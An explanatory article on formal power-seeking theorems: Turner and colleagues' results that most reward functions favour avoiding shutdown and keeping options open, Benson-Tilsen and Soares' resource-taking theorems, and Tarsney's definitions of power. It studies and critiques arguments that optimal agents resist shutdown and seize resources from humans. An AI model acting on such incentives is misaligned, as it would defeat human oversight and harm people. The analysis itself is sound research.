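Under Turner and colleagues' definition, most utility functions favour one option over another if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour the first as strictly favour the second. They compare this to a vote within each orbit, which the first option never loses. Turner and Tadepalli generalised the definition to larger majorities, requiring that at least *n* times as many members strictly favour the first option as strictly favour the second. In the shutdown example, *n* is 2.

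This is weaker than the ordinary meaning of "most" in one way, because it allows ties. If staying on led only to A, then S and A would each be better in half the members of an orbit with distinct utilities, so "most" would favour staying on and "most" would also favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues also give conditions under which the reverse claim is false, to exclude such cases.

The definition is demanding in another way, because a claim about most orderings fails if the majority in even one orbit favours the other option. Suppose the agent can have either A for certain or a lottery that gives S, A and B a one-third chance each. If the outcomes have utilities 1, 0 and 0 in some order, the lottery is always worth ⅓, while A is worth 1 in one member of the orbit and 0 in the other two, so two out of three members favour the lottery. If the utilities are 1, 1 and 0, the lottery is always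 worth ⅔ and A is worth 1 in two members, so two out of three favour A. Since the majority favours a different option in each orbit, neither option is preferred by "most" orderings under this definition.

The definition also compares only two options at a time. Turner and colleagues point out that the orbit members that agree with one comparison need not agree with another. If shutdown leads to one outcome, a small room to two others, and a large room to three more, all with different utilities, then two thirds of the orbit prefer the small room to shutdown, and three fifths prefer the large room to the small one. But only a third have both preferences.

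Because the result must hold in every orbit, it doesn't depend on how common each orbit is. Within an orbit, though, each member counts equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some members might be likelier than others, which is a question about the prior over preferences. Tarsney instead starts from a probability distribution assumed to be permutation-symmetric, so swapping which outcomes get which utilities doesn't change how probable the assignment is. The two approaches agree in the shutdown example. If at least twice as many members of every orbit favour staying on as favour shutdown, then a utility function drawn from any permutation-symmetric distribution is at least twice as likely to favour staying on as to favour shutdown.

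### How the share grows with the number of options

A majority of two thirds isn't overwhelming, but it grows as the agent gets more options. Suppose that staying on gives access to *k* outcomes, and that all *k* + 1 outcomes have different utilities. There are (*k* + 1)! ways to assign the utilities, where the exclamation mark means multiplying together all the whole numbers up to that one. S gets the highest utility in *k*! of them, because the remaining utilities can go to the other outcomes in any order. The share that favours staying on is therefore

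1 − *k*!/(*k* + 1)! = *k*/(*k* + 1)

This share is 67% for two outcomes, 90% for nine and 99% for ninety-nine. Ties below the top do not change it. If *m* ≥ 2 outcomes tie for best, the agent is indifferent in *m*/(*k* + 1) of the orbit and strictly favours staying on in the rest.

Turner described this pattern in *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets For Optimal Policies* (2021), using a choice between candy now and waiting for either chocolate or a hug. The share of an orbit that favours each side depends on the ratio of outcomes between the sides, so one outcome against ten gives the same share as two against twenty. Turner argued that in the real world a surviving agent can do trillions of things and a dead one can do very little, so nearly every member of an orbit would favour survival. In a 2023 note on the post, Turner called its narrow technical claims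 correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because real training doesn't produce agents that optimally pursue a reward function.

If there were two distinct ways of being shut down and staying on led to only one outcome, then by the same arithmetic two thirds of an orbit with distinct utilities would favour shutdown. The count also assumes that the agent can bring about each outcome for certain. When actions have uncertain results or the agent earns rewards along the way, working out which option is favoured more often, and by how much, requires the theorems on Markov decision processes.

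### From utility functions to preference orderings

Those theorems count reward functions, whereas premise 2 is about preference orderings. Turner's 2021 post on coherent preferences connects the two. Let φ be a relabelling, which sends each outcome to some outcome and never sends two to the same place. For a lottery L, let φ(L) be the lottery that results from replacing each prize *o* with φ(*o*) and leaving the probabilities alone. The permuted ordering ≺ᵩ is then defined by

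L ≺ᵩ M exactly when φ(L) ≺ φ(M)

where "L ≺ M" means that the agent strictly prefers M to L. To find out how the new agent compares two lotteries, we relabel the prizes in both and ask the old agent.

Turner's lemma is that if ≺ is coherent and has utility function *u*, then ≺ᵩ has the utility function *u*∘φ, which gives each outcome *o* the number *u*(φ(*o*)). The proof takes five lines:

1. L ≺ᵩ M exactly when φ(L) ≺ φ(M), by definition.
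2. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, φ(L) ≺ φ(M) exactly when φ(L) has a lower expected utility than φ(M), as measured by *u*.
3. Write the utilities as a column of numbers **u**, and the probabilities in L and M as columns **l** and **m**. Relabelling the prizes moves the probabilities to different rows, which is the same as multiplying by a grid of 0s and 1s called a permutation matrix, **P**. The inequality becomes **u**ᵀ(**Pl**) < **u**ᵀ(**Pm**), where **u**ᵀ is **u** written as a row.
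4. Matrix multiplication gives the same result wherever we put the brackets, so (**u**ᵀ**P**)**l** < (**u**ᵀ**P**)**m**.
5. The row **u**ᵀ**P** lists the numbers *u*(φ(*o*)) for each outcome in turn. So the inequality holds exactly when the average of *u*∘φ is lower under L than under M.

The fourth line contains the idea of the proof, which is that rearranging the prizes with the utilities fixed has the same effect as rearranging the utilities with the prizes fixed. Relabelling also preserves coherence, because ≺ᵩ ranks lotteries by the expected value of a utility function.

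Edouard Harris reported a mistake in the first version of the post in the comments. Turner had originally defined the permuted ordering with the reverse relabelling, φ⁻¹, but gave its utility function as *u*∘φ, which doesn't match. Suppose S, A and B have utilities 3, 2 and 1, and φ sends S to A, A to B, and B to S. Then *u*∘φ gives S, A and B the utilities 2, 1 and 3, so the agent likes B best. The original definition leads to *u*∘φ⁻¹, which gives them 1, 3 and 2, so the agent likes A best. The error is easy to miss because it disappears for simple swaps, which are their own reverses.

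Turner corrected the definition and kept the lemma. As Harris noted, the error did not affect the main conclusion. With finitely many outcomes, going through all the relabellings in reverse produces the same orbit in a different order. Harris thought the difference might matter if someone extended the result to infinite outcome spaces.

### Why the shares match exactly

The lemma pairs each permuted ordering with a permuted utility function, but proving that the shares are equal takes one more step. Many utility functions represent the same ordering, since multiplying by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change any preference. If two functions in the same orbit represented one ordering, the orbit of functions would have more members than the orbit of orderings, and the shares might differ. Turner addressed this in a footnote, correctly noting that rescaling a utility function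 never affects which options are best, so any representative will do. But this doesn't show that no ordering is counted twice.

Different utility functions in the same orbit represent different preference orderings. To see why, let *v* and *w* be functions in the same orbit that represent the same ordering. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, *w* = *av* + *b* for some positive *a*. Relabelling only changes which outcome gets which number, so *v* and *w* have the same highest value, H, and the same lowest value, h. Since *a* is positive, the order of the values is preserved, so H = *a*H + *b* and h = *a*h + *b*. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives H − h = *a*(H − h). If H and h differ, *a* must be 1 and *b* must be 0, so *v* and *w* are the same function. If H equals h, every outcome has the same utility, so the orbit has only one member.

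So each orbit of coherent orderings has the same number of members as the matching orbit of utility functions, and the same proportion of them favour any given option. Whatever holds for most utility functions, in the orbit sense, also holds for most coherent orderings. The converse also holds, because every utility function represents some coherent ordering, so every orbit of functions has a matching orbit of orderings.

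The lemma carries a majority for power among utility functions over to preference orderings. It works equally well for any other preference between lotteries, so the majority for power has to be established separately.

### Whether coherence is evidence of power-seeking

Turner also concluded that, where the theorems on power apply, coherence is "Bayesian evidence" that an agent prefers to stay alive and keep its options open. For this to be true, coherent agents must have these preferences more often than incoherent agents do. Even if we treat all the members of an orbit as equally likely, the lemma covers only the coherent agents in that comparison.

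Suppose that two thirds of coherent agents would stay on, and that coherent and incoherent agents are equally common. If half of the incoherent agents would stay on, then an unknown agent stays on with probability 58%, and learning that it is coherent raises this to 67%. If two thirds of the incoherent agents would stay on, learning that an agent is coherent leaves the probability at 67%. If 90% of them would, learning that an agent is coherent lowers the probability from 78% to 67%.

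What incoherent agents do depends on how they are incoherent. Consider an agent with circular preferences, which prefers S to A, A to B, and B to S. If it plans ahead, it foresees that staying on would lead it to choose A over B, and it prefers S to A, so it chooses shutdown. The only other agent in the orbit has the reverse preferences and chooses shutdown for the same reason. But if these agents don't plan ahead, and stay on whenever they prefer some available outcome to shutdown, both stay on. In this example, the proportion of circular agents that stay on is 0% or 100%, depending on whether they plan ahead, compared with 67% of coherent agents with distinct utilities.

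Turner and Tadepalli's later results also make coherence look less important. One of the agents they studied is "Boltzmann-rational", which means it usually chooses better outcomes but sometimes chooses worse ones. It may choose differently when it faces the same options twice, so no single ordering describes its choices. In the Pac-Man example, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0, its average chance of survival across the orbit is two thirds, the same as the share of perfect maximisers that survive. An agent that picks one of the three final outcomes at random also survives two thirds of the time. Both agents tend to survive, without being coherent maximisers, because two of the three outcomes involve survival.

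Coherence does make a difference compared with picking each *action* at random, since an agent that did that would choose staying on over shutdown only half the time. Turner and Tadepalli liken this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination. Turner's claim is plausible if coherent agents are compared with agents whose behaviour isn't organised around outcomes at all, but much less plausible if they are compared with capable agents that have a few inconsistencies, which is probably the more realistic comparison for an advanced machine.

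Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, thought that Turner's post "could be pretty important" for a different reason. Researchers had long disagreed about whether the distinction between goal-directed and other AI systems mattered, and Demski found the idea too vague to engage with. Demski read Turner as giving it a technical meaning, in which most coherent preferences are goal-directed because they lead to the behaviour people expect of agents, such as staying alive. Coherent preferences over complete histories of actions and observations instead generally lead to behaviour that looks random. Demski called this a plausible formal stand-in for the distinction, but wasn't sure how it would advance the wider debate.

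It is an odd stand-in when applied to a single agent. An agent that wants only to be shut down, and works hard to achieve it, has as clear a goal as the chess robot, but it doesn't do what would be best under most preferences. Whether the agent belongs to the majority also depends on its surroundings. If it had several distinct ways to be shut down and only one thing to do while on, most of its orbit would favour shutdown too, though the agent itself would be the same.

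## Theorems on power in Markov decision processes

A general theorem has to describe the agent's surroundings, because whether most of an orbit favours staying on depends on what the agent could do afterwards. Turner and colleagues describe these surroundings with Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which is the branch of AI where agents learn from rewards. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. A reward function gives every state a number, which the agent receives at each time step it spends in that state. Turner and colleagues fix everything except the reward function, then ask which actions are best under most reward functions the agent could have.

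### An environment with two rooms

In the main example, an agent in a start state can go to a terminal state, which it can never leave, or into one of two rooms. Each room has an entrance and two inner states, L₁ and L₂ on the left and R₁ and R₂ on the right. In the left room, the agent can stay in L₁ indefinitely, but from L₂ it must return to L₁ at the next step. In the right room, it can stay in either inner state. The right room therefore contains a copy of the left room, plus the option to stay in R₂.

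The agent values later rewards less than earlier ones, multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A policy specifies an action for each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total discounted reward.

Turner and colleagues summarise each policy by its visit distribution, which records how much discounted time the agent can expect to spend in each state. For a state *x*, the entry is

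*f*(*x*) = P(in *x* at step 0) + γP(in *x* at step 1) + γ²P(in *x* at step 2) + …

If γ = 0.9 and the agent goes straight to the terminal state, the entries are 1 for the start state and 9 for the terminal state. If it enters the right room and settles in R₂, they are 1 for the start state, 0.9 for the entrance and 8.1 for R₂. A policy's value is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the reward in that state. This reduces the problem of choosing an endless sequence of actions to a choice from a finite list of visit distributions.

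The visit distribution also connects the model to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Its entries always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. Dividing them by that total turns the distribution into a lottery over states, and the agent ranks these lotteries by expected reward. The reward function is then a utility function with states as outcomes, so whatever holds for most reward functions also holds for most coherent orderings of such lotteries. But coherence alone doesn't require an agent to value its future as a sum of separate rewards for the states it passes through.

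Some visit distributions are never uniquely best. An agent in the right room could alternate between R₁ and R₂ forever, but it could always do at least as well by staying in whichever has the higher reward. Turner and colleagues call such distributions dominated and can ignore them in their theorems. In the left room, alternating is sometimes the best option, because the agent can't stay in L₂.

### How POWER works

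Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Let *V*(*s*, *R*) be the highest expected total discounted reward an agent can get from state *s* under reward function *R*. This value indicates how well the agent can achieve one goal from *s*, so averaging it over many reward functions gives a first measure of power.

The plain average has two defects. It includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can no longer do anything about. It also usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues therefore subtract the current reward and rescale the rest:

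POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*, *R*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here E is the average over reward functions drawn from a chosen distribution. After the subtraction, the remaining steps have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes the weights add up to 1, so POWER is on the same scale as the rewards.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. One draw averages 1/2, the higher of two draws averages 2/3, and the highest of three averages 3/4. Three of the states then have the following POWER values.

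- At the terminal state, the agent gets the same reward at every step whatever it does. POWER is 1/2.
- At R₁, the agent can have the higher of two rewards at every future step. POWER is 2/3.
- At L₁, the agent can stay or alternate. Either way, it is in L₁ at steps 2, 4, 6 and so on, where its reward averages 1/2. At steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, it can have the higher of the two rewards. After rescaling, the odd steps have a total weight of 1/(1 + γ) and the even steps have γ/(1 + γ), so POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

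For a very impatient agent, L₁ has nearly as much POWER as R₁, because only the next step matters. As γ approaches 1, L₁'s POWER falls to 7/12, or about 0.58. The agent can reach two inner states in each room, so counting reachable states would not distinguish the rooms. Turner and colleagues reject reachability measures for this reason.

Delay also reduces POWER. A state where the agent has to wait one step before choosing among three terminal states has a POWER of (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, whereas a state with an immediate choice between two terminal states has a POWER of 2/3. The first state has more POWER only if γ is above 2/3.

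### The main theorems

One set of options contains a copy of another if some relabelling of the states turns every option in the second set into an option in the first. The theorems apply to environments with this kind of symmetry. The symbol ≥ₘₒₛₜ means "at least as large in most cases", using the orbit sense of "most".

**States with more options have more POWER.** If the visit distributions available from *s* contain a copy of the undominated ones available from *s*′, then for every discount rate

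POWER(*s*, γ) ≥ₘₒₛₜ POWER(*s*′, γ)

POWER depends on a distribution over reward functions, so each orbit here consists of relabelled distributions. A permutation-symmetric distribution, such as the uniform one above, is the only member of its orbit, so *s* has at least as much POWER as *s*′ under that distribution.

**Keeping options open tends to be optimal and to lead to more POWER.** Suppose that the agent is in state *s*, and that the options beginning with action *a* contain a copy of those beginning with action *b*. Suppose also that the agent can reach the states that lie beyond *a* and *b* only by taking one of these two actions. Then for every discount rate

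P(*a* is optimal at *s*) ≥ₘₒₛₜ P(*b* is optimal at *s*)

where P is the probability for a reward function drawn from the distribution. If the distribution puts all its weight on one reward function, each probability is 0 or 1, and the result becomes a count of reward functions within an orbit. Action *a* also leads to at least as much expected POWER as *b* for most distributions, provided that *b* doesn't lead back to *s*.

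**Agents that maximise average reward tend towards larger sets of final options.** This result is for an agent that cares only about its average reward in the long run. Such an agent chooses among long-run patterns, meaning the share of time it eventually spends in each state. Let D and D′ be two sets of these patterns. If D contains a copy of D′, and no other undominated pattern spends any time in the states that D and D′ use, then

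P(a pattern in D is best) ≥ₘₒₛₜ P(a pattern in D′ is best)

There is a simple corollary for any state *x* where the agent could stay forever. If it could also stay forever in some other state, then

P(some pattern other than staying in *x* is best) ≥ₘₒₛₜ P(staying in *x* is best)

So agents that maximise average reward tend not to settle in any particular state chosen in advance, such as shutdown.

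### Why a copy is enough

The proofs pair reward functions as in the earlier Pac-Man example, but they compare whole sets of options. Let A be the larger set and B the smaller one, and suppose that swapping some labels turns every option in B into an option in A. In the example, we swap the two entrances, L₁ with R₁, and L₂ with R₂. Let A(*R*) and B(*R*) be the value of the best option in each set under reward function *R*.

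1. Suppose that *R* strictly favours the smaller set, so B(*R*) > A(*R*). Let *R*′ be the reward function we get from *R* by making the swap.
2. If we relabel an option and the rewards together, its value stays the same, because each reward still goes with the same amount of time. The best option in B under *R* therefore has a copy in A that is worth just as much under *R*′, which means that A(*R*′) ≥ B(*R*).
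3. For the same reason, any option in B is worth as much under *R*′ as its copy in A is worth under *R*. So B(*R*′) ≤ A(*R*).
4. Together, these give A(*R*′) ≥ B(*R*) > A(*R*) ≥ B(*R*′), so *R*′ strictly favours the larger set.
5. Making the swap again takes us back to *R*, so no two reward functions have the same partner.

Every reward function that favours B therefore has its own partner in the same orbit that favours A. The theorem also has a condition about other routes, because getting from "*a* is better than *b*" to "*a* is optimal" requires the swap to leave the agent's other actions unchanged.

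The pairing doesn't work in reverse. In the table below, the agent cares only about long-run average reward, and every state not listed in the first column has a reward of 0.

| Rewards | Best average on the left | Best average on the right | Better room |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ = 1 | 1 | 0 | left |
| After the swap: R₁ = 1 | 0 | 1 | right |
| L₂ = 1, R₁ = 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | right |
| After the swap: R₂ = 1, L₁ = 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | right |

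The first two rows are a matched pair. The last two both favour the right room, because an agent that likes L₂ best can be there only half the time. Reward functions like these are why the right room is better more often than the left. With independent uniform rewards, it is better in about 60% of cases.

An impatient agent may have no such tendency. At γ = 0, it cares only about the next state, which is the entrance to one of the rooms. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, it is equally likely to prefer either entrance. The theorem allows such ties.

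### Shutdown and Pac-Man

Turner and colleagues apply these ideas to a small environment from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. The agent can settle in any of eleven states, one of which represents shutdown. If rewards are independent and identically distributed with no ties, the earlier formula *k*/(*k* + 1) applies with *k* = 10, so a sufficiently patient agent avoids shutdown under 10/11 of reward functions.

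The same share holds if the agent will be shut down unless it acts to prevent this. Turner and colleagues remark that the preventive action can be as complex as we like. This is true in their model only because the agent is so patient that any finite effort is negligible compared with an endless future. An agent that discounts more heavily might lose more by resisting than it gains. The model also assumes that the agent can resist and knows how.

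They also argue that avoiding shutdown will be favoured in any reasonable model of a real task that has a shutdown state, so nobody needs to write down the exact model. This is plausible as long as the model has far fewer shutdown states than other states where the agent could settle.

Pac-Man is a larger example of the same kind. Suppose we keep the game's rules but ignore its score, so that a reward function can value any state of the game. Death to a ghost leads to only one ending, whereas escape leaves many open, so players that maximise average reward tend to escape. A typical reward function assigns an unrelated number to every state, and Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), points out that it would be hard to work out the best policy for even one such function. The symmetry argument establishes the tendency to escape without working out any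 of these policies.

The result doesn't show that most players try to live forever. Suppose that the final screen records where the player died. A player that most wants to die in the far corner will also escape the first ghost, because being caught early would prevent that ending. Staying alive is useful to this player only until it reaches the corner.

### More POWER but less often optimal

The theorems don't show that agents always move towards the state with the most POWER, and Turner and colleagues give a counterexample. Turner retells it as a story in the post *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* and credits the idea to Rohin Shah, a coauthor of the paper. In the story, someone can go to college, which leads to a choice of two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third career or to college.

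For simplicity, suppose only the careers are rewarding, their rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, and the person is very patient but would still rather start a given career sooner than later. The two schools then compare as follows.

| First step | Careers still open afterwards | POWER as γ approaches 1 | How often it is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade school | 3 | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| College | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

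Trade school gives more POWER because all three careers remain open afterwards. But two of them require college, and someone who wants either of those has no reason to go to trade school first. Trade school is the best first step only for people who like the third career best, and they make up a third of the total because each career is equally likely to be the favourite.

The example doesn't conflict with the theorem on average reward. That theorem compares separate sets of final options, here the two careers that need college and the one that needs trade school, and the larger set is optimal more often. POWER counts every career still open after trade school, including the two that are easier to reach another way. The example also doesn't conflict with the theorem on keeping options open, since college is accessible by both routes.

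Shah and Vanessa Kosoy had noticed that Turner was reading too much into an earlier version of the results. Turner responded in the post that the college example rules out any theorem that agents will seek the future states with the most power or resources, wherever those states are. An agent's likely behavior depends on where it starts, and some powerful states are too far out of the way to be worth visiting.

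Extra power is useful to an agent only if it helps the agent get something it prefers to what it could already get. Most coherent preferences therefore favour a detour through a powerful state only if the outcomes that require the detour outnumber those that don't, or are at least the best outcomes under most of those preferences.

### Limits of the theorems

The theorems cover finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Pac-Man qualifies, because everything relevant is on the screen, but most real tasks involve hidden information. The larger set of options must also contain an exact copy of the smaller set. If doors in the left room jammed 2% of the time and doors in the right room jammed 3%, there might be no such copy. The share of reward functions that favour each room would probably change very little, but the theorem would no longer guarantee a majority in every orbit.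 *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* lists these "almost similar" cases as future work.

The agents in these theorems choose optimally, unlike some in Turner and Tadepalli's later work. POWER also assumes that an agent can find the best policy for whatever goal it has. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this sometimes gives strange results. For example, there is a policy under which someone buys the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that this person has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues suggest a variant that measures what an agent can achieve using policies it knows how to find. On this variant, an agent that doesn't know about some of its options may have more power in a place it knows well.

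The theorems use "most" in a sense that allows ties, so they do not guarantee a majority of any particular size. Later results guarantee larger majorities when there are several separate copies of the smaller set.

An action can win every pairwise comparison and still be optimal for fewer than half of goals. In the two-room environment, with independent uniform rewards and an agent that cares about its long-run average reward, the right room is best in about 47% of cases, the left room in 29%, and the terminal state in 24%. The right room beats either alternative in a pairwise comparison, but the agent should go elsewhere in about 53% of cases. Turner and colleagues give a similar example, in which the action that is optimal most often is optimal for two fifths of reward functions. Tarsney emphasises that in more complicated choices, the options may have no overall ranking by power.

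In these theorems, "seeking POWER" means taking an action that leads to more POWER than some alternative would, even if the agent ends up with no more than it had before. Turner and colleagues show that no action can increase POWER in expectation when γ = 1. The agent can already reach from its current state anything it could reach later, and delay doesn't matter to it, so it can only avoid losing options. With discounting, an agent can gain POWER by moving closer to a valuable choice. In the earlier example with a one-step wait and three terminal states, POWER at γ = 0.9 rises from 0.725 to 0.75 once the wait is over.

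This makes the results more convincing as an account of why agents would avoid shutdown than of why they would accumulate power. They also concern an agent's ability to achieve its own goals rather than its power over other people, and that ability can grow without reducing anyone else's. Turner acknowledges in his thesis that nobody yet has a formal account of when POWER-seeking agents disempower others.

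### Resources

The thesis informally extends the argument to resources. It compares the final states an agent could reach with $1,000 and two months to those it could reach with $1,000,000 and two years. The second set should be much larger, so Turner speculates that optimal agents tend to seek nearly all the resources they can get, which would bring them into conflict with humans.

In the college example, an agent with $1,000,000 can do most of what it could do with $1,000, but an agent that wants one of those things does not need to get rich. The argument works if the outcomes that require the larger sum greatly outnumber the others and all outcomes are equally likely to be the agent's favourite. The first condition is plausible if we describe outcomes in enough detail. The second is an assumption about the prior over preferences.

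*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) instead builds resources into the model. It divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent allocates its resources among the regions and acts in each one, and some actions produce new resources. The agent's total utility is the sum of the separate utilities of each region's final state. The agent is indifferent to a region if all of that region's possible final states have the same utility.

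Their main concept is a "cheap lunch", which is a plan for one region that may need resources to get started but has no lasting cost and yields something extra. Building solar panels is an example, since they eventually pay back the energy that went into making them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three theorems about such plans:

1. If the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with some optimal strategy for the rest of the universe, then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from the region.
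2. If those resources also let the agent achieve something elsewhere that is better than anything it could achieve without outside resources, then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region.
3. The second result still holds if the agent cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the difference between the best and worst states of the region. If that difference is 5 units of utility and the resources are worth 8 units elsewhere, every optimal strategy takes some.

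Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits. The agent wants as many bits as possible to be 1, with more weight on some regions than others. It can destroy a bit to gain a unit of energy, and spend a unit of energy to flip a bit. If the agent gives no weight to a region and there are enough 0s elsewhere, every optimal strategy destroys all the bits in that region or all but one. If the agent does give the region weight, it destroys or flips all the 0s there except at most one. They compare this region to the part of the universe inhabited by humans, whose preferences the agent would be unlikely to satisfy in either case.

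They acknowledge that the theorems are not mathematically difficult. The agent maximises utility, extra resources never harm it, and it takes them when they help. Taking resources from a region need not ruin it, because even a single profitable action counts as taking them. The conclusion about humans therefore also depends on how much the agent could gain by taking everything and how much it would lose by doing so.

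Benson-Tilsen and Soares show what an agent will do if its utility function meets certain conditions. The main difference from the later paper is that they don't count utility functions, so a claim about "most" utility functions requires a separate argument that most of them meet those conditions. Their assumption that utility is a sum over regions already excludes many, such as that of an agent that wants two regions to match. Turner and colleagues don't assume that resources exist or that the agent's goals depend on them, but they do need symmetries in the environment. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, discusses both models as part of a series of power-seeking theorems and disputes how much such results establish.

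## Power as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about

The theorems on Markov decision processes assume that an agent values its future as a discounted sum of rewards. Tarsney objects that results with such specific assumptions about goals and environments give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals and environments. In his framework, the agent makes a finite series of choices that ends in some outcome. It receives no rewards along the way, and it can have any utility function over the outcomes.

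### Decision trees and random agents

In a decision tree, the agent chooses the branch at some points, at others the branch is random with fixed probabilities, and every path ends in an outcome. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each choice it might face, which can include tossing a coin. Each strategy produces a lottery over outcomes. Tarsney measures an agent's power at a point in the tree by the set of lotteries it can still bring about from there. The wider the set, the more power the agent has, and his four definitions of power differ in what makes one set wider than another.

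With three outcomes, we can draw every lottery as a point in a triangle. Each corner is one outcome for certain, the centre is an equal chance of all three, and a point nearer to a corner generally gives that outcome a higher probability. The lotteries available to an agent form a region without holes or dents, because the agent can randomise between any two strategies with any odds and so reach every point on the line between their lotteries. A utility function corresponds to a direction across the triangle in which lotteries get steadily better. The agent prefers the point in its region that lies furthest in that direction.

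To represent ignorance about an agent's goals, Tarsney imagines drawing its utility function, with values between 0 and 1, from a probability distribution with three properties:

- It is permutation-symmetric, so it treats all outcomes alike.
- It is regular, so every set of utility functions with a non-zero volume has a non-zero probability. No kind of goal is ruled out in advance.
- It is almost surely non-uniform, so there is zero probability that the agent values all outcomes equally. Such an agent would have no goals to speak of.

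The utilities need not be independent of one another or evenly spread between 0 and 1. A "random agent" maximises the expected value of a utility function drawn this way, and picks at random when its options tie.

Suppose a random agent has to choose between two positions, one of which gives it more power by some definition. Power in that sense is weakly convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other, strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the more powerful position, and absolutely convergent if the agent always chooses that position with probability 1. Here "always" means for every such pair of positions and every distribution with the three properties.

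### Inclusion and interiority

Under the simplest definition, **inclusion**, one position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. In the triangle, the smaller region lies within the larger one, though their edges may touch. Tarsney's Proposition 1 is that power in this sense is strictly but not absolutely convergent.

For example, suppose one position lets the agent choose between A and B, while another lets it choose among A, B and C. The smaller region is one side of the triangle and the larger is the whole triangle. An agent that likes C best prefers the larger region. Any other agent is indifferent and tosses a coin. If no two outcomes have the same utility, a random agent likes C best with probability 1/3, so it chooses the larger region with probability 1/3 + ½ × 2/3 = 2/3.

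The general proof starts with a lottery that only the larger region contains. We can always draw a straight line that separates this lottery from the whole smaller region. (With more than three outcomes, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent.) The direction perpendicular to the line gives a utility function that ranks the extra lottery above everything in the smaller region. Slightly different utility functions do the same, and regularity gives this set of functions a positive probability. No utility function ranks the smaller region higher, so the larger region is the more likely choice.

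A stricter definition, interiority, requires every lottery in the weaker position to lie strictly inside the stronger position's region, with room on all sides. Proposition 2 is that power in this sense is absolutely convergent. Starting from its favourite lottery in the weaker position, an agent in the stronger position has room to move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, and it prefers the result unless it is indifferent among all the outcomes.

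This condition is hard to meet. No region can extend past the triangle's edges, where at least one outcome has zero probability. So if the weaker position lets the agent rule out even one outcome, its region touches an edge, and no other position beats it by this definition. In the earlier example, where shutdown leads to S and staying on leads to a choice between A and B, shutdown is a corner of the triangle, so interiority doesn't rank the two options. Inclusion doesn't either, because staying on never leads to S. Tarsney accepts that real options will rarely if ever satisfy either definition, since nearly every action closes off something that another would have left open.

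### Allowing for relabelling

**Permuted inclusion.** If we don't know what an agent wants, our measure of its power shouldn't depend on which particular outcomes it can bring about. Tarsney therefore lets us relabel the outcomes in the smaller set of lotteries before checking whether the larger set includes it. In the triangle, this means we can flip the smaller region over or rotate it by a third of a turn, but not slide or stretch it. Turner and colleagues' theorems use a similar condition, that one set of options contain a copy of another. Permuted inclusion also ranks the shutdown example correctly, because swapping S with A puts the shutdown lottery among those available to an agent that stays on.

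Power in this sense is weakly but not strictly convergent (Proposition 3). Weak convergence follows from symmetry, much as in Turner and colleagues' theorems, because a random agent is as likely to prefer a set of lotteries to its relabelled copy as to prefer the copy.

Tarsney gives a counterexample to strict convergence in which an agent chooses between going up and going down. Going up leads to a single lottery, with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) for the outcomes A, B and C. Going down leads to a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping A and B in the upper lottery gives the first lower lottery, so going down gives strictly more power by this definition. The table gives the expected utilities for an agent that cares about only one outcome.

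| Outcome with utility 1 | Up | Down, first lottery | Down, second lottery | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | up |
| B | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | down |
| C | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | either |

The same pattern holds for every utility function. The upper lottery's expected utility exceeds that of the first lower lottery by (*u*(A) − *u*(B))/6 and that of the second by (*u*(A) − *u*(B))/3. So the agent goes up if it prefers A to B and down if it prefers B to A, and symmetry makes the two preferences equally likely. The three lotteries lie on a straight line, with the upper one at one end, its copy in the middle and the extra lottery at the other end. The extra lottery therefore only benefits agents that would have gone down without it.

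Tarsney's last definition, **permuted interiority**, requires the relabelled copy of the smaller region to lie strictly inside the larger one. According to Proposition 4, power in this sense is strictly but not absolutely convergent.

By symmetry, at least half of all agents like the copy at least as much as the original. All of them choose the stronger position, because it offers something better than anything in the copy. To get a majority, we also need some agents that prefer the original to its copy but prefer the stronger position to both. We can find them by gradually changing a utility function that ranks the original higher into one that ranks the copy higher. At some point the two are equally good, and the stronger position is strictly better than either. Just before that point, the original is better than its copy but still worse than the stronger position. Regularity gives utility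 functions like this a positive probability.

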